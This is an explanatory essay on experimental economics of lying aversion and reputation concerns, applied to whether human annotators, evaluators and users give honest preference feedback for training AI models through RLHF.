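# Lying aversion, guilt and the honesty of human feedback to AI

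## How experiments measure lying, and where human judgement enters AI training

Lying aversion is the willingness to give up money or other gains to avoid saying something one knows is false. Economists and psychologists measure it in small experiments where a participant knows something nobody else does and earns more by misreporting it. A misreport is any report that differs from what the reporter knows or believes, even if it isn't stated as a claim, such as pressing the wrong button on purpose.

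Developers of AI models rely on reports of the same private kind. They ask people which of two answers from a model is better, or whether an answer is harmful, and use the replies to train and test their models. These ratings, comparisons and corrections are called human feedback. A developer cannot see what a rater really thinks, just as an experimenter cannot see a die that someone rolls in private. Because of this similarity, developers may be able to learn something about their raters' honesty from the experiments, though the two settings also differ in important ways.

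### What economists assumed

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) shows, from 90 experimental studies, that people lie surprisingly little. Economists had assumed for decades, as the paper recalls, that people misreport private information whenever it pays. That assumption belongs to a general theory of crime that economists usually trace to a 1968 paper by Gary Becker. *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (Mazar, Amir and Ariely, 2008) illustrates the theory with someone passing a gas station, who weighs the cash on offer, the chance of getting caught and the size of the punishment, and robs it if the balance is favourable; conscience plays no part in the decision. The theory is useful for designing audits and fines, and it predicts that everybody will claim the maximum when detection is impossible.

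Tax data had long fit this view poorly. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) point out that most studies of tax compliance find more compliance than audit and penalty rates alone would predict. But taxpayers may overestimate the chance of an audit, and outsiders seldom know how much tax someone owed.

That second difficulty is general, because an observer must know the truth to call a report false, and private information is hidden from the observer. Experimenters cannot identify individual lies unless they arrange to see the truth, but participants may then suspect they are being watched and behave better because of it.

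### Four tasks

Much of the evidence comes from four tasks that deal with this problem in different ways. The table below follows the comparison in *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019), a pooled analysis of more than five hundred experiments.

| Task | What the participant alone knows | What the participant reports | Who loses from a lie | Where a lie shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
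| Die roll | The number rolled | A number, each with its own payoff | No identifiable person | In the group only |
| Coin flip | The side that came up | The winning or the losing side | No identifiable person | In the group only |
| Matrix task | How many puzzles she solved | A count | No identifiable person | In the group, or in individuals if the experimenter secretly matches the sheets |
| Sender-receiver game | Which option pays the other player more | A message to that player | The other player | In individuals |

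In experiments where no identifiable person loses money when a participant lies, the experimenter pays and usually does not tell participants what happens to any leftover money.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi devised the die-roll task. At the end of unrelated experiments in Zurich, students rolled a die in private and typed in the result of their first roll. Reporting a number from 1 to 5 earned them that many Swiss francs (a franc was then worth about $0.80), and reporting a 6 earned them nothing. The experimenters invited students to keep rolling to check that the die was fair, and stayed out of the room, so they could not catch any individual student lying. But they knew that a fair die gives each payoff to about 17% of people.

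This is enough to estimate lying from group data. Suppose 8% of a large group report the worst outcome, when a fair die would give it to 17%. If nobody who rolled something better claims to have rolled the worst, then the 8% are all telling the truth, and another 9% of the group rolled the worst outcome but reported something else. So about 53% (9/17) of those who rolled the worst outcome lied about it. These people had the most to gain from lying. Someone who rolled the second-best number has less reason to lie, so Gerlach and colleagues treat such an estimate as an upper bound on the share of liars.

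Among the 389 Zurich students who played the basic version for the first time, 6.4% reported the zero payoff. Honest people roll every number equally often, so Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi multiplied by six and estimated that 39% were honest. Another 35% reported the top payoff, and a similar calculation suggests that at most 22% would claim the maximum whatever they rolled. Some 27% reported a 4, far more than would be expected to roll one, so some students lied but claimed a franc less than they could have, which the old theory cannot explain.

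These estimates are less reliable than they look, because the honest share is calculated from a handful of people. In one batch of 79 students who played the same basic game, only two reported the zero payoff, and the same multiplication would make just 15% of them honest. Modest claims are also not always a sign of honesty. When the experimenters removed the die and let 34 students simply pick a payoff, five took less than the maximum, although no rule required it.

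The coin-flip task has only two outcomes. Bucciol and Piovesan (2008), in *Luck or Cheating*, ran it at a summer camp in Padua with children aged 5 to 15. Each child stepped behind a wall, tossed a coin that was white on one side and black on the other, and won tokens for snacks by reporting white. In the group that heard no warning against cheating, 85% reported white. If half of them tossed white, about 70% of those who tossed black reported white anyway, though we can't tell which children they were. A child who tossed black could only tell the truth or claim the whole prize, and so could not tell the kind of small lie that some Zurich students seem to have preferred.

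To compare tasks with different payoffs, researchers use the standardized report, a scale on which 0 is the average payoff of honest reporting and 1 is the highest possible payoff. For groups that claim more than honest reporting would bring, the formula is

standardized report = (average claim − honest average) / (maximum claim − honest average).

The Zurich students claimed 3.52 francs on average. Honest claims would have averaged 2.50 and the maximum was 5, so the group's score is 1.02 / 2.50, or about 0.41. A few people lying as much as possible or many people lying a little can produce the same score, so the scale measures how much a group overclaims, not how many of its members lied.

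In the matrix task, the private fact is a person's own performance. Mazar and colleagues gave students four minutes and 20 grids of 12 numbers, and asked them to find the two numbers in each grid that add up to ten. An experimenter checked the work of some students, who had solved 3.1 grids on average. Others kept their worksheets and only reported a total, and those given no moral reminder claimed 4.2 on average. The gap may not all be lying, because students can add badly or miscount. Some later versions use a hidden code to link each worksheet to its owner's claim, which reveals individual overclaiming but requires deceiving the participants. Mazar and colleagues also found that recalling the Ten Commandments eliminated the cheating, but FORRT's entry on *The Dishonesty of Honest People* records a failed replication in 2018 with 4,674 participants.

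In the sender-receiver game, which the economist Uri Gneezy introduced in 2005, a lie can harm another participant. The sender learns that one option pays her more and the other pays the receiver more. She then tells the receiver, truthfully or not, which option is better for the receiver. The receiver, who knows only the message, chooses for both. Because the experimenter set the payoffs, every false message can be identified, but the sender's intention is harder to determine. Gerlach and colleagues cite work by Matthias Sutter in which some senders tried to deceive by telling the truth, because they expected the receiver to disbelieve it.

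### From a comparison to a trained model

Human judgement most commonly enters a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer takes a model that can already write and has it produce two answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people tend to score single answers inconsistently (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

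The developer then uses a large collection of such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the usual rule. If *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

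Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices that people actually made as likely as possible. Finally, the developer trains the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, and may repeat the process with new comparisons.

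The formula uses only the recorded choice, so a click after ten minutes of thought counts as much as a click after one second unless the developer adds a way to tell them apart. Random careless clicks mostly pull the predicted probabilities towards 50% and make the differences between scores less clear. Clicks that all err in the same direction are worse because they can change which kind of answer scores higher, and the reward model then repeats the error across a great many answers that no person reads.

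Annotators are paid to label training data. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an early and influential case, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and chose them with a screening test. More recently, Anthropic reported in its system card for the model Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) that workers on outside platforms do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the training material. Developers often buy this work from vendors. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a smaller contract as worth about $500,000 over six weeks, and complains that some data companies failed to deliver what they had promised until the customer threatened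 them. An annotator's pay may therefore depend on a firm with its own reasons to deliver quickly.

Evaluators judge how good or how safe a model is. They may be contractors too. OpenAI, for example, also hired labellers who had produced none of the training data, to see whether the model pleased people other than those who had trained it. Other evaluators work for outside organisations that test a model and share the results with its developer, and they may care more about influence or reputation than about a fee. Users give feedback in the course of ordinary use. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which one she prefers, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes that her choice is used to train a later reward model. She isn't paid, and at best she gets a future model more to her taste, which everybody else gets as well. "Rater"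 here means any annotator, evaluator or user.

### One annotator and four kinds of bad feedback

An annotator working from home for a data company might see a chatbot user's question about a landlord who has kept a deposit, along with two long answers, A and B. She is asked to click on the better one and earns a small sum for each pair. Reading both answers properly takes several minutes and clicking takes a second, so she has a reason to skip the reading. She may also want A to win because it sides firmly with the tenant. She rents her own flat and would like the chatbot to talk that way to everyone, even though she can see that B gets the law right.

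Suppose she clicks A. If she read both answers but misunderstood the law, she made an honest error, like the student who miscounted his grids. Her click matches what she believes, so it is not a misreport. Lying aversion could not have prevented the error, because it can only restrain someone who knows the report is false.

If she clicked without reading, she was shirking, which means submitting work without the effort it is supposed to involve. Her click falsely implies that she compared A and B, but it doesn't contradict any belief she held about them, because she never formed one. A participant in a die-roll task would do much the same by typing in a number without rolling.

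She might also make false claims about herself or her work. She could claim to be a trained lawyer to get better-paid legal questions, or tick a box to confirm that she had checked every citation when she had checked none. These lies most closely resemble those in laboratory experiments, because she knows the truth and can gain by lying about it.

Strategic feedback is a misreport meant to move the trained model towards what the rater wants. The annotator reads both answers, concludes that B is better and clicks A. Her pay is the same either way, and any reward comes through a model that many other people's choices have also shaped, whereas a false die report earns cash within the hour. None of the four tasks imitates this situation very well. Strategic feedback is also easy to confuse with sincere disagreement. If the annotator sincerely thinks that a good answer to a tenant should take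 the tenant's side, she is reporting her opinion honestly when she clicks A, even if the developer dislikes it.

### A die has a true value

All the estimates of lying in die and coin experiments depend on knowing how often each result would be reported if everyone were honest. Each roll or toss has a true value, even though the experimenter cannot see it. An annotator's preference between two answers often has no true value that anyone else can check. Some of the annotator's work is checkable, for instance when the question has a numerical solution. But there is no known benchmark, like the one-sixth chance of rolling each number on a die, for the share of honest annotators who should prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one.

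Disagreement between annotators is poor evidence of dishonesty. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that OpenAI's annotators, whom it had selected for agreeing with one another, agreed 76% of the time, and that Anthropic's researchers found 63% agreement among theirs. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time.

Raters may not even have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that RLHF relies on the assumption that each person has a preference and that the task captures it. Some responses reflect a genuine preference, but others are what survey researchers call non-attitudes, given by people who have no opinion and answer because someone asked. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever strikes them, and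 some responses are artifacts of a confusing task. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of prompts that meant nearly the same thing in PRISM, a public collection of ratings of chatbot answers. The scores differed by 15 points or more in about 20% of the pairs, though the raters may have been honest both times.

Randomising the order of answers gives a developer a weaker version of the check that the die provides. If a computer decides at random which answer appears on the left, the better answer will be there about half the time, so a group of careful readers should choose the left-hand answer about half the time too. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend randomised order as a way to detect raters who settle for whatever is quickest. Too many left-hand choices suggests shirking in the group, much as too few bad rolls suggests lying, although an honest reader may also favour the answer she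 read first. The check cannot detect an annotator who wants the tenant's answer to win, because she will choose it whichever side it appears on. She will also choose it again if the same pair comes back next week, so consistency tests will class her choice as a genuine preference.

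## The case that people weigh who gains and who loses from a lie

The annotator who thinks B is better but wants A to win may still click B, perhaps because she cares about the people who will use the chatbot. If choosing A trains it to give bad legal advice, a tenant may lose a dispute over a deposit. On this view, people value a report only for its outcome. They compare what would follow from the truth with what would follow from a lie, for themselves and for others, and make the report that leads to the outcome they prefer. Economists call preferences over what other people receive social preferences, which include altruism, a taste for fairness and spite.

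This view is attractive because it doesn't have to assume that people dislike lying itself. It can explain why someone who would never cheat a neighbour pads an insurance claim, and why kind people tell comforting lies. Experimenters can also test it. If only outcomes matter, people should lie to get an outcome exactly as often as they would choose that outcome when no lie is needed.

### Gneezy's deception game

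Gneezy ran this test in the study that introduced the sender-receiver game. The sender told the receiver which of two divisions of money was better for the receiver. Most receivers believed the message, and most senders expected them to. Gneezy varied the sums across three treatments, with 75 senders in each. In a control, other participants chose between the same two divisions without sending a message.

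| If the receiver follows a true message (sender, receiver) | If the receiver follows a false message (sender, receiver) | Senders who lied | Control participants who chose the selfish division | Lying rate as a share of the control rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 36% | 66% | 55% |
| $5, $15 | $6, $5 | 17% | 42% | 40% |
| $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 52% | 90% | 58% |

When a lie earned the sender one dollar and cost the receiver one dollar, 36% of senders lied. When the sender's gain stayed at one dollar but the receiver's loss rose to ten, only 17% lied. When both amounts were ten dollars, 52% lied. The senders evidently considered both their own gain and the receiver's loss. If they had weighed only their own gain against a fixed aversion to lying, the rate would not have fallen from 36% to 17%, because the gain was one dollar in both cases.

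In the control, two-thirds of people would take the extra dollar at the receiver's expense if they could simply choose it, but only about one-third would lie for it. Outcomes alone don't explain that gap, which counts against the pure version of the view. *Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) lists both distributional preferences and a fixed aversion to lying among the explanations that don't fully account for Gneezy's data. Gneezy proposed that a person takes the truthful outcome as her reference point, then weighs what she would gain by lying against the loss she would impose. In this more defensible version of the view, people do dislike lying, but how much they dislike it depends on the harm the lie does.

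### Two kinds of people, or a range

Hurkens and Kartik (2008) replied in *Would I lie to you?* that Gneezy's figures don't establish that people dislike a harmful lie more than a harmless one. Suppose that half of all people never lie, and that the other half lie whenever they prefer the outcome. The control measures how many people prefer the selfish division, so the lying rate in each treatment should be half the control rate, which gives 33%, 21% and 45%. Gneezy observed 36%, 17% and 52%. Nobody in this hypothetical population cares whether a lie is harmful, beyond preferring some outcomes to others. Fewer people lie when the receiver would lose ten dollars because fewer people want that outcome.

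The last column of the table makes the same comparison without assuming that the share is exactly half. If the population consists of these two types, the lying rate should be a constant share of the control rate. The shares run from 40% to 58%, but chance could easily produce differences of this size, and the 40% is based on just 13 liars. Hurkens and Kartik ran similar experiments and could not reject the two-type hypothesis there either. These results don't confirm the hypothesis, because samples this small are also compatible with a dislike of lying that varies moderately with the harm.

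The difference matters to anyone who relies on other people's reports. If people come in two fixed types, an employer should try to hire the honest ones, and reducing the temptation for the rest will do little unless she removes it altogether. If people vary by degrees, she can reduce lying by making it less tempting.

Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013), in *Preferences for Truthfulness*, tested for fixed types by tempting the same people several times with different payoffs. They asked 261 participants, recruited from classes at the University of Zurich, to imagine heading a company that had earned 31 cents a share. The market expected 35 cents, and participants could legally announce that figure. Announcing 35 always paid 1.50 Swiss francs, while announcing 31 paid between 0.30 and 1.50, so honesty cost between 0 and 1.20 francs. A computer played the market and accepted every announcement,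 so no other participant could lose.

In the simplest form of their model, a person tells the truth if her lying cost is greater than the value she places on the money she would give up. With only two types, for whom the lying cost is either zero or infinite, the share of truth-tellers should stay the same at every price above zero. It fell steadily instead:

| Cost of telling the truth (francs) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
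|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who told the truth | 82% | 52% | 31% | 23% | 21% |

Nearly a third of participants were honest when it cost 30 centimes but not when it cost 1.20 francs. This is hard to reconcile with two fixed types of people, and differences between samples cannot explain it because the same people made all five choices. But answering five versions of one question may have prompted participants to vary their replies. Also, 18% announced the false figure even when it earned them nothing extra, perhaps because some were just playing the part of an executive who has to please the market.

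The result only partly supports the consequences view. Participants were sensitive to their own gain, but in the four versions where honesty cost money they still told the truth 32% of the time, even though a lie would have hurt nobody. Some may have imagined a victim, since those who thought that announcing 35 cents would hurt other people were more often honest. This link weakened once Gibson and colleagues controlled for how far each participant regarded truthfulness as something not to be traded for money, and that attitude predicted honesty much better.

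### Lies that help both sides

A lie that hurts nobody offers a cleaner test of this idea. *White Lies* (Erat and Gneezy, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of helpful lie. An altruistic white lie helps another person but leaves the liar worse off. A Pareto white lie helps them both, and is named after the Pareto improvement, economists' term for a change that benefits someone and harms no one. If people weigh only gains and losses, everybody should be willing to tell a Pareto white lie.

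Erat and Gneezy told each sender that a die had come up 2 and asked her to send the receiver a message naming the number. The receiver, who knew nothing about the payoffs, then picked a number. Both players got $20 if he picked 2 and $30 if he picked any other number. A sender who expected him to trust her could therefore earn each of them an extra $10 by naming a wrong number. Still, 35% of senders named 2. Erat and Gneezy concluded that many people have a pure aversion to lying, independent of any concern about outcomes.

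Vanberg (2017) pointed out in *Who never tells a lie?* that this conclusion depends on what the senders expected the receiver to do. Suppose the receiver follows the message with probability *p* and otherwise picks one of the other five numbers at random. A true message then leads to the lower payoff with probability *p*. A false message leads to it with probability (1 − *p*)/5, because the receiver has to ignore the message and then happen to pick the true number. Telling the truth therefore gives a lower expected payoff than lying only if *p* is greater than 1/6. A sender who is confident that the receiver will ignore her message can raise both players' expected payoffs by telling the truth.

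Vanberg repeated the experiment with 106 senders in Heidelberg and asked them afterwards what they had expected. Of the 32 who told the truth, 24 expected the receiver to choose a different number, and 19 of those 24 said they had wanted the maximum payoff. Depending on how one treats the doubtful cases, between 6% and 16% of senders behaved as if they had a pure aversion to lying. Vanberg didn't pay for accurate answers to the questionnaire, so he treated these figures as suggestive and designed two new experiments in which senders could be confident the receiver would follow their message.

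In one of them, 36 participants played repeatedly in fixed pairs, and both members of a pair knew that they would always earn the same amount. In the other, 40 participants played a similar game in which receivers could announce beforehand whether they would follow the message. Vanberg found that senders always lied when a lie would earn both players more and they had reason to expect the receiver to follow it. This is the best evidence for the consequences view, though the set-up may have made lying easier. The instructions for the fixed pairs called the players a team, and giving a teammate a false number for the team's benefit may feel more like a good move in a game than like deceiving someone.

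Other experiments give more mixed results. Cartwright, Xue and Brown (2021), in *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?*, reviewed 13 studies and classed ten as showing a significant aversion to lies that help both sides. Nine of the studies also allowed a comparison with selfish lies, and people were more willing to tell lies that help both sides in only five of them. In their own experiment, in Britain and China, one participant tossed coins and marked another's guesses. The markers overclaimed modestly, and by about the same amount whether this helped or hurt the guesser.

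Biziou-van-Pol, Haenen and colleagues (2015), in *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?*, report a finding that is harder to reconcile with the view. In their task, a lie could either raise both people's pay from 10 to 15 cents, or cost the liar one cent and raise the other person's pay from 10 to 30. People who behaved altruistically and cooperatively in other games were, as expected, less averse than others to the lie that cost them a cent. But they were more averse than others to the lie that raised both people's pay, even though it would also have helped the other person.

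Vanberg offers a way to reconcile some of this by pointing out that a lie in a die-roll task does have a possible victim, the experimenter, who pays for it. There is also a possible victim in an experiment by Rosaz and Villeval that closely resembles paid evaluation. A supervisor graded a worker's output on a five-step scale, and the grade determined what both of them earned. "Medium" always paid the supervisor best. The results that Cartwright and colleagues reproduce include 47 cases of low output, where a medium grade would have paid the worker more as well. Supervisors gave that grade in 25 cases and told the truth in 20. In another 55 cases output was high, and a medium grade would have cut the worker's pay from 23 to 16. Supervisors gave it in 24 of them. They were only slightly less willing to misreport at the worker's expense than to the worker's benefit. We would expect a larger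 difference if sympathy for the worker were the main thing keeping them honest.

### Withholding good information

Concern about what others receive can also lead people to lie. A spiteful person misreports because the truth would benefit someone else. In *Strategic information transmission and social preferences* (Cabrales, Feri and colleagues, 2025), a sender knew the colour of an object that might be valuable to her, to the receiver, to both or to neither. When it had no value to her, she earned 20 points whatever happened, while a receiver who knew the colour could earn 100 or 160. About a third of the messages sent in this situation were false, although the sender had nothing to gain from lying.

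Some of these false messages were probably mistakes, since 17% of messages were false even when the truth helped both players and neither greed nor envy gave a reason to lie. To see whether envy explained the rest, Cabrales and colleagues had participants choose between divisions of money, and classed them as envious if, for example, they preferred two euros each to two for themselves and four for someone else. When the object was worth nothing to either player, envious senders were about 13 percentage points less likely to tell the truth. Participants' aversion to lying, measured with Gibson's company task, made a difference only when both players wanted the object, so that the truth would cost the sender money.

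The envy explanation is incomplete. Envy should have mattered most when the object was valuable to the receiver, because that was when an informed receiver got furthest ahead of the sender. But over the whole experiment, its effect in that case was smaller and could have been due to chance. Suspicion also seems to have played a part. Truthful messages rose from 66% to 77% in a version where the sender never had a stake and receivers knew it. Still, Maggian and Villeval (2015), in *Social preferences and lying aversion in children*, found that selfishness and envy were the main motives for lying among children aged 7 to 14, though most of the children were strongly averse to lying.

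### What the view predicts for the annotator

If the annotator skips the reading, she saves several minutes on each pair, and the company gets one slightly less reliable comparison among many thousands. The company is also far richer than she is. Gneezy expected people to lie more readily the wealthier the other side is, as when an employee lies to an employer, because the same loss then seems to matter less. On this view, if she thinks only the company is harmed, she will shirk whenever nobody checks. Hiring kind people might not help much. Cabrales and colleagues cite work by Kerschbamer and others in which altruists lied less than other people only when the lie hurt someone.

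This view is harder to apply to the company's customers. Suppose her careless click made the chatbot's answers worth a hundredth of a cent less to each of a million users. The total harm would be $100, far more than she could gain by skipping one pair, but no user would notice it. In the experiments with a second player, the liar had one partner and a definite sum of money at stake, so the results don't show whether people add up tiny losses to strangers or ignore them. The view's prediction depends heavily on which they do.

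The annotator may also be tempted to click A because it sides with the tenant, and she may see no harm in doing so. If she thinks tenants would be better off with a chatbot that takes their side, she will see her misreport as a white lie, and the more she cares about tenants, the more reason she has to tell it. But the same concern would restrain her if she pictured a tenant who trusted the chatbot and lost in court. A developer who accepted the consequences view would therefore try to change what annotators believe about the harm, perhaps by showing them what happens to users who act on bad legal advice.

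Information of that kind would do little to deter an annotator who resents the company or expects the model to take her job. She might mark down a good answer just to stop the company from benefiting, with no gain to herself, as some of the envious senders seem to have done. But those senders could see exactly how far ahead the other player would get, whereas an annotator can only guess how much her rating is worth to the company. If she guesses that it is worth almost nothing, she has little reason to mark the answer down out of spite.

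## The case that people pay to be honest and to look honest

Someone who cares only about who gains and who loses has little reason to be honest in a die-roll task, because the only loser is the experimenter, and few students probably minded that. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tested whether it matters who loses by giving another student whatever part of the five francs a student didn't claim. Of the 78 students who played this version, 26.9% claimed all five francs, compared with 27.5% of the 80 who played the basic version in the same sessions. Claims were slightly lower overall, but the difference could be due to chance.

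Something other than sympathy therefore seems to keep many people from lying. They may have a lying cost, meaning that they lose utility from lying itself, whatever others believe. Or they may care about their reputation for honesty, meaning what an observer who sees their report infers about whether they lied.

### Lies that stop short of the maximum

A simple lying cost doesn't easily explain why so many students in Zurich claimed four francs instead of five. Suppose that lying feels worse the more money it brings in. If each extra franc adds less discomfort than the one before, anyone who lies at all will claim five. If each extra franc adds more discomfort, liars will stop after gaining a certain amount, say two francs. Students who rolled a 2 will then claim four, but those who rolled a 4 will claim five, so no more than a sixth of students will claim four. This argument led Fischbacher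 and Föllmi-Heusi to suspect that some students were disguising their lies. But it isn't conclusive, because Abeler and colleagues show that a lying cost can produce a surplus of fours if it has a fixed part as well as a rising part. The fixed part keeps people who rolled a 4 from lying for one more franc.

Claiming four francs disguises a lie well only if it looks more innocent than claiming five. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi paid 60 other students to guess what the players had reported. The 41 who had never taken part guessed, on average, that 17% had claimed four francs and 28% had claimed five, so they thought claims of four were about as common as honest rolling would make them. But claiming four was actually a poor disguise, because 39% of those claims were lies, compared with 52% of the claims of five, assuming everyone who rolled a 4 or a 5 reported it truthfully.

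Students may lie more once they have experience with the task. Through an accident of recruitment, 111 students took part twice, and the share claiming four or five francs rose from 52% to 77%. Of the 23 who claimed four the first time, 15 claimed five the second time. But a quarter of the returning students claimed four the second time, so inexperience doesn't fully explain partial lying. Some may have wanted to avoid looking greedy, like the few who took less than the maximum when there was no die to roll.

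### Ninety studies of one task

All 90 studies that Abeler and colleagues pooled used the die-roll task or a close variant. The data cover 270,616 reports by 44,390 people in 47 countries. About half of the participants were students, and the rest included children, bankers and nuns.

The average standardized report was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical task with a top prize of one dollar, honest people would take home 50 cents on average and people who lied as much as possible would take home the dollar. Actual participants took home 62 cents. The Zurich students, at 0.41, were less honest than average.

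Abeler and colleagues found four regularities:

1. The average claim is far below the maximum, and remains so when people report many times or when the prize is larger.
2. People never all make the same report, whatever the odds of each outcome.
3. When all outcomes are equally likely, people report the better-paid ones at least as often as the worse-paid ones, and usually more often.
4. When there are more than three outcomes, people report some outcome below the maximum more often than it occurs. With six outcomes, this is true of the second-best one in almost every experiment.

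These regularities count against the idea that people care only about money and about looking honest. If that were so, a person's actual roll would not affect what she wanted to report, and the models that Abeler and colleagues built on this idea often predict that everybody will report the same number. The pooled data also confirm that it matters little in this task who loses the money. In almost a dozen of the studies the money came from another participant, and people behaved very much as they did in the other studies.

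### Three explanations and four tests

Many other explanations fit all four regularities. Abeler and colleagues wrote out eleven of them as mathematical models, most of which belong to one of three families. In lying-cost models, people dislike making a false report, whatever anyone else does or thinks. In social-comparison models they take their cue from others, and may mind lying less when lying is common, or resent earning less than other people. In reputation models they care what an observer will conclude from the report. (Abeler and colleagues also put guilt aversion, a reluctance to give others less than they expect, in the reputation family.)

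To distinguish between the families of models, they ran new experiments with more than 1,600 students in Nottingham and Oxford. The table gives the predictions of one leading model from each family. The reputation model in the table also assumes that people dislike lying itself.

| What changes, or what to look for | Lying cost only | Lying cost that shrinks when others lie | Lying cost plus reputation for honesty | What happened |
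|---|---|---|---|---|
| The high outcome becomes more likely | No effect | Less lying | More lying | More lying |
| People expect others to claim the high outcome more often | No effect | More high claims | Could go either way | No significant effect |
| The experimenter can see the true outcome | No effect | No effect | Reports change | Less overclaiming |
| Anyone claims less than the visible true outcome | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

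In the first test, students drew a chip worth £4 or £10 from an envelope of 50 and wrote its value on a payment sheet. In one group 10% of the chips were worth £10, and in the other 60% were. Abeler and colleagues chose the group sizes so that about 131 students in each were expected to draw £4. In the group where £10 chips were rare, 80 students reported £4, which implies that 39% of those who drew it lied. In the group where £10 chips were common, 43 students reported £4, which implies that 67% lied.

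This increase of almost 30 percentage points is hard to explain with a lying cost alone. A student who draws £4 gains the same £6 from the same lie in either group, but a claim of £10 is much easier to believe when most of the chips are worth £10.

The second test changed students' beliefs about how many other people had claimed £10. Abeler and colleagues asked 340 students to imagine that either 20–30% or 70–80% of earlier participants had done so, and then to estimate the real figure. The average estimate was 41% in the low group and 62% in the high group. The students then drew chips, 10% of which were worth £10, and 55% of the low group and 49% of the high group claimed £10. If people lied more readily when they thought others did, the high group should have claimed £10 more often.

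This test is less decisive than it looks, because the samples were large enough to detect a difference of about 15 points but not a small one, and an earlier study by Rauhut found that people did follow others. The result also doesn't support the reputation model, which is compatible with an effect in either direction or no effect. However, every social-comparison model that Abeler and colleagues considered also fails at least one of the other tests.

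In the third test, 155 students each drew a chip numbered 1 to 10 in private and were paid the number they reported in pounds. For another 133, a computer drew the number, and each student was supposed to take that many pound coins from an envelope on the desk. The experimenter could later compare the missing coins with the computer's record. Students claimed considerably less when the computer had recorded the draw, even though the experimenter didn't know who had sat at which desk.

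A wish not to look like a liar explains this well, but the two procedures also differed in how students could cheat. A student with an envelope of chips could draw again and keep the better number, which may feel less like lying than misreporting a number shown on a screen.

The recorded draws also showed whether any student claimed less than they were due. None did, though some models predict it, for instance because people dislike being better off than others. People may behave differently when nobody can see the draw. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg, whose model appears below, mention a die-roll experiment with nuns in which no nun reported either of the two highest-paying numbers.

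### The formula that survived

Only two of the eleven models passed all the tests, and both combine a lying cost with a concern for reputation. In one of them, a person cares whether observers think she lied this time. In the other, she cares whether they think she is the sort of person who minds lying. Abeler and colleagues give a simple version of the first:

utility = *r* − *c* × (1 if the report is false, 0 if it is true) − *θ* × *Λ*(*r*)

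Here *r* is the payment for the report and *c* is the fixed disutility of telling a lie. *Λ*(*r*) is the share of people making that report who are lying, and *θ* is how much the person minds being suspected. The last term applies to honest people too, because an observer who cannot see the truth will suspect everyone who makes the same report equally.

Suppose a coin toss pays £5 for heads and nothing for tails. Let *c* be £3 for everyone, and let *θ* be spread evenly across the population from £0 to £12. (Abeler and colleagues use the same values to fit the die-roll data.) Someone who tosses tails and reports tails gets nothing, but nobody suspects her of lying, because she had nothing to gain from it. If she reports heads instead, she gets £5, minus £3 for lying, minus *θ* times the share of heads reports that are lies.

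If that share is one in three, she will lie when a third of her *θ* is less than £2, that is, when her *θ* is below £6, which is true of half the population. Among 100 people, 50 toss heads and say so. Of the 50 who toss tails, 25 report heads and 25 tell the truth. That makes 75 reports of heads, of which 25, or one in three, are lies. This matches the assumed share, and nobody would gain by changing her report, so this is an equilibrium.

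The formula also gives the effects found in the tests. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a report of heads is more believable, and 59% of those who toss tails will lie. If it lands heads 10% of the time, about 24% will. The students who drew chips lied more in both groups (67% and 39%), but the difference between the groups was similar. If the experimenter can see how a fair coin lands, anyone who lies is certain to look like a liar, so she will lie only if her *θ* is below £2. The share of liars among those who toss tails then falls from a half to a sixth.

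Partial lies appear once there are more than two outcomes. With a die that pays £1 to £6 and the same values of *c* and *θ*, 37% of claims of £6 are lies in equilibrium, but only 15% of claims of £5. Someone who rolled a 1 will claim £6 if her *θ* is below about £4.50. If it is between £4.50 and about £6.70, she will claim £5, giving up a pound to look less suspicious, and if it is higher she will tell the truth. The predicted shares of people claiming £1 to £6 are 7%, 13%, 17%, 17%, 20% and 27%, close to the average in the pooled studies.

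The model fits the data this closely only if it includes both an aversion to lying and a concern for reputation. If the aversion to lying is removed, the predicted reports are far from the data. Removing the concern for reputation worsens the fit less, but the model can then no longer explain why people lie more when high outcomes are common, or why they lie less when someone can see the draw.

The simple formula still makes some bad predictions. When the experimenter can see the draw, disguising a lie is pointless, so every liar should claim the maximum. But about 40% of the liars in the recorded version claimed less. If high outcomes are rare, the formula also allows a second equilibrium, in which eight out of ten people who draw the high payment claim the low one to avoid suspicion. Some people may care that much about looking honest, but probably not most.

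### Other accounts of the wish to look honest

Several other economists developed similar ideas at about the same time. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, also found that more people lie partially when the experimenter cannot see the outcome, and that partial lying becomes more common when the best outcome is less likely. That makes sense if people lie partially to look honest, because claiming a very rare outcome invites suspicion.

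Khalmetski and Sliwka (2017), in *Disguising Lies*, use almost the same formula as Abeler and colleagues, except that people differ in how much they dislike lying and all mind suspicion equally. In equilibrium, liars spread their claims over the highest numbers so that the extra money from a higher claim exactly offsets the extra suspicion.

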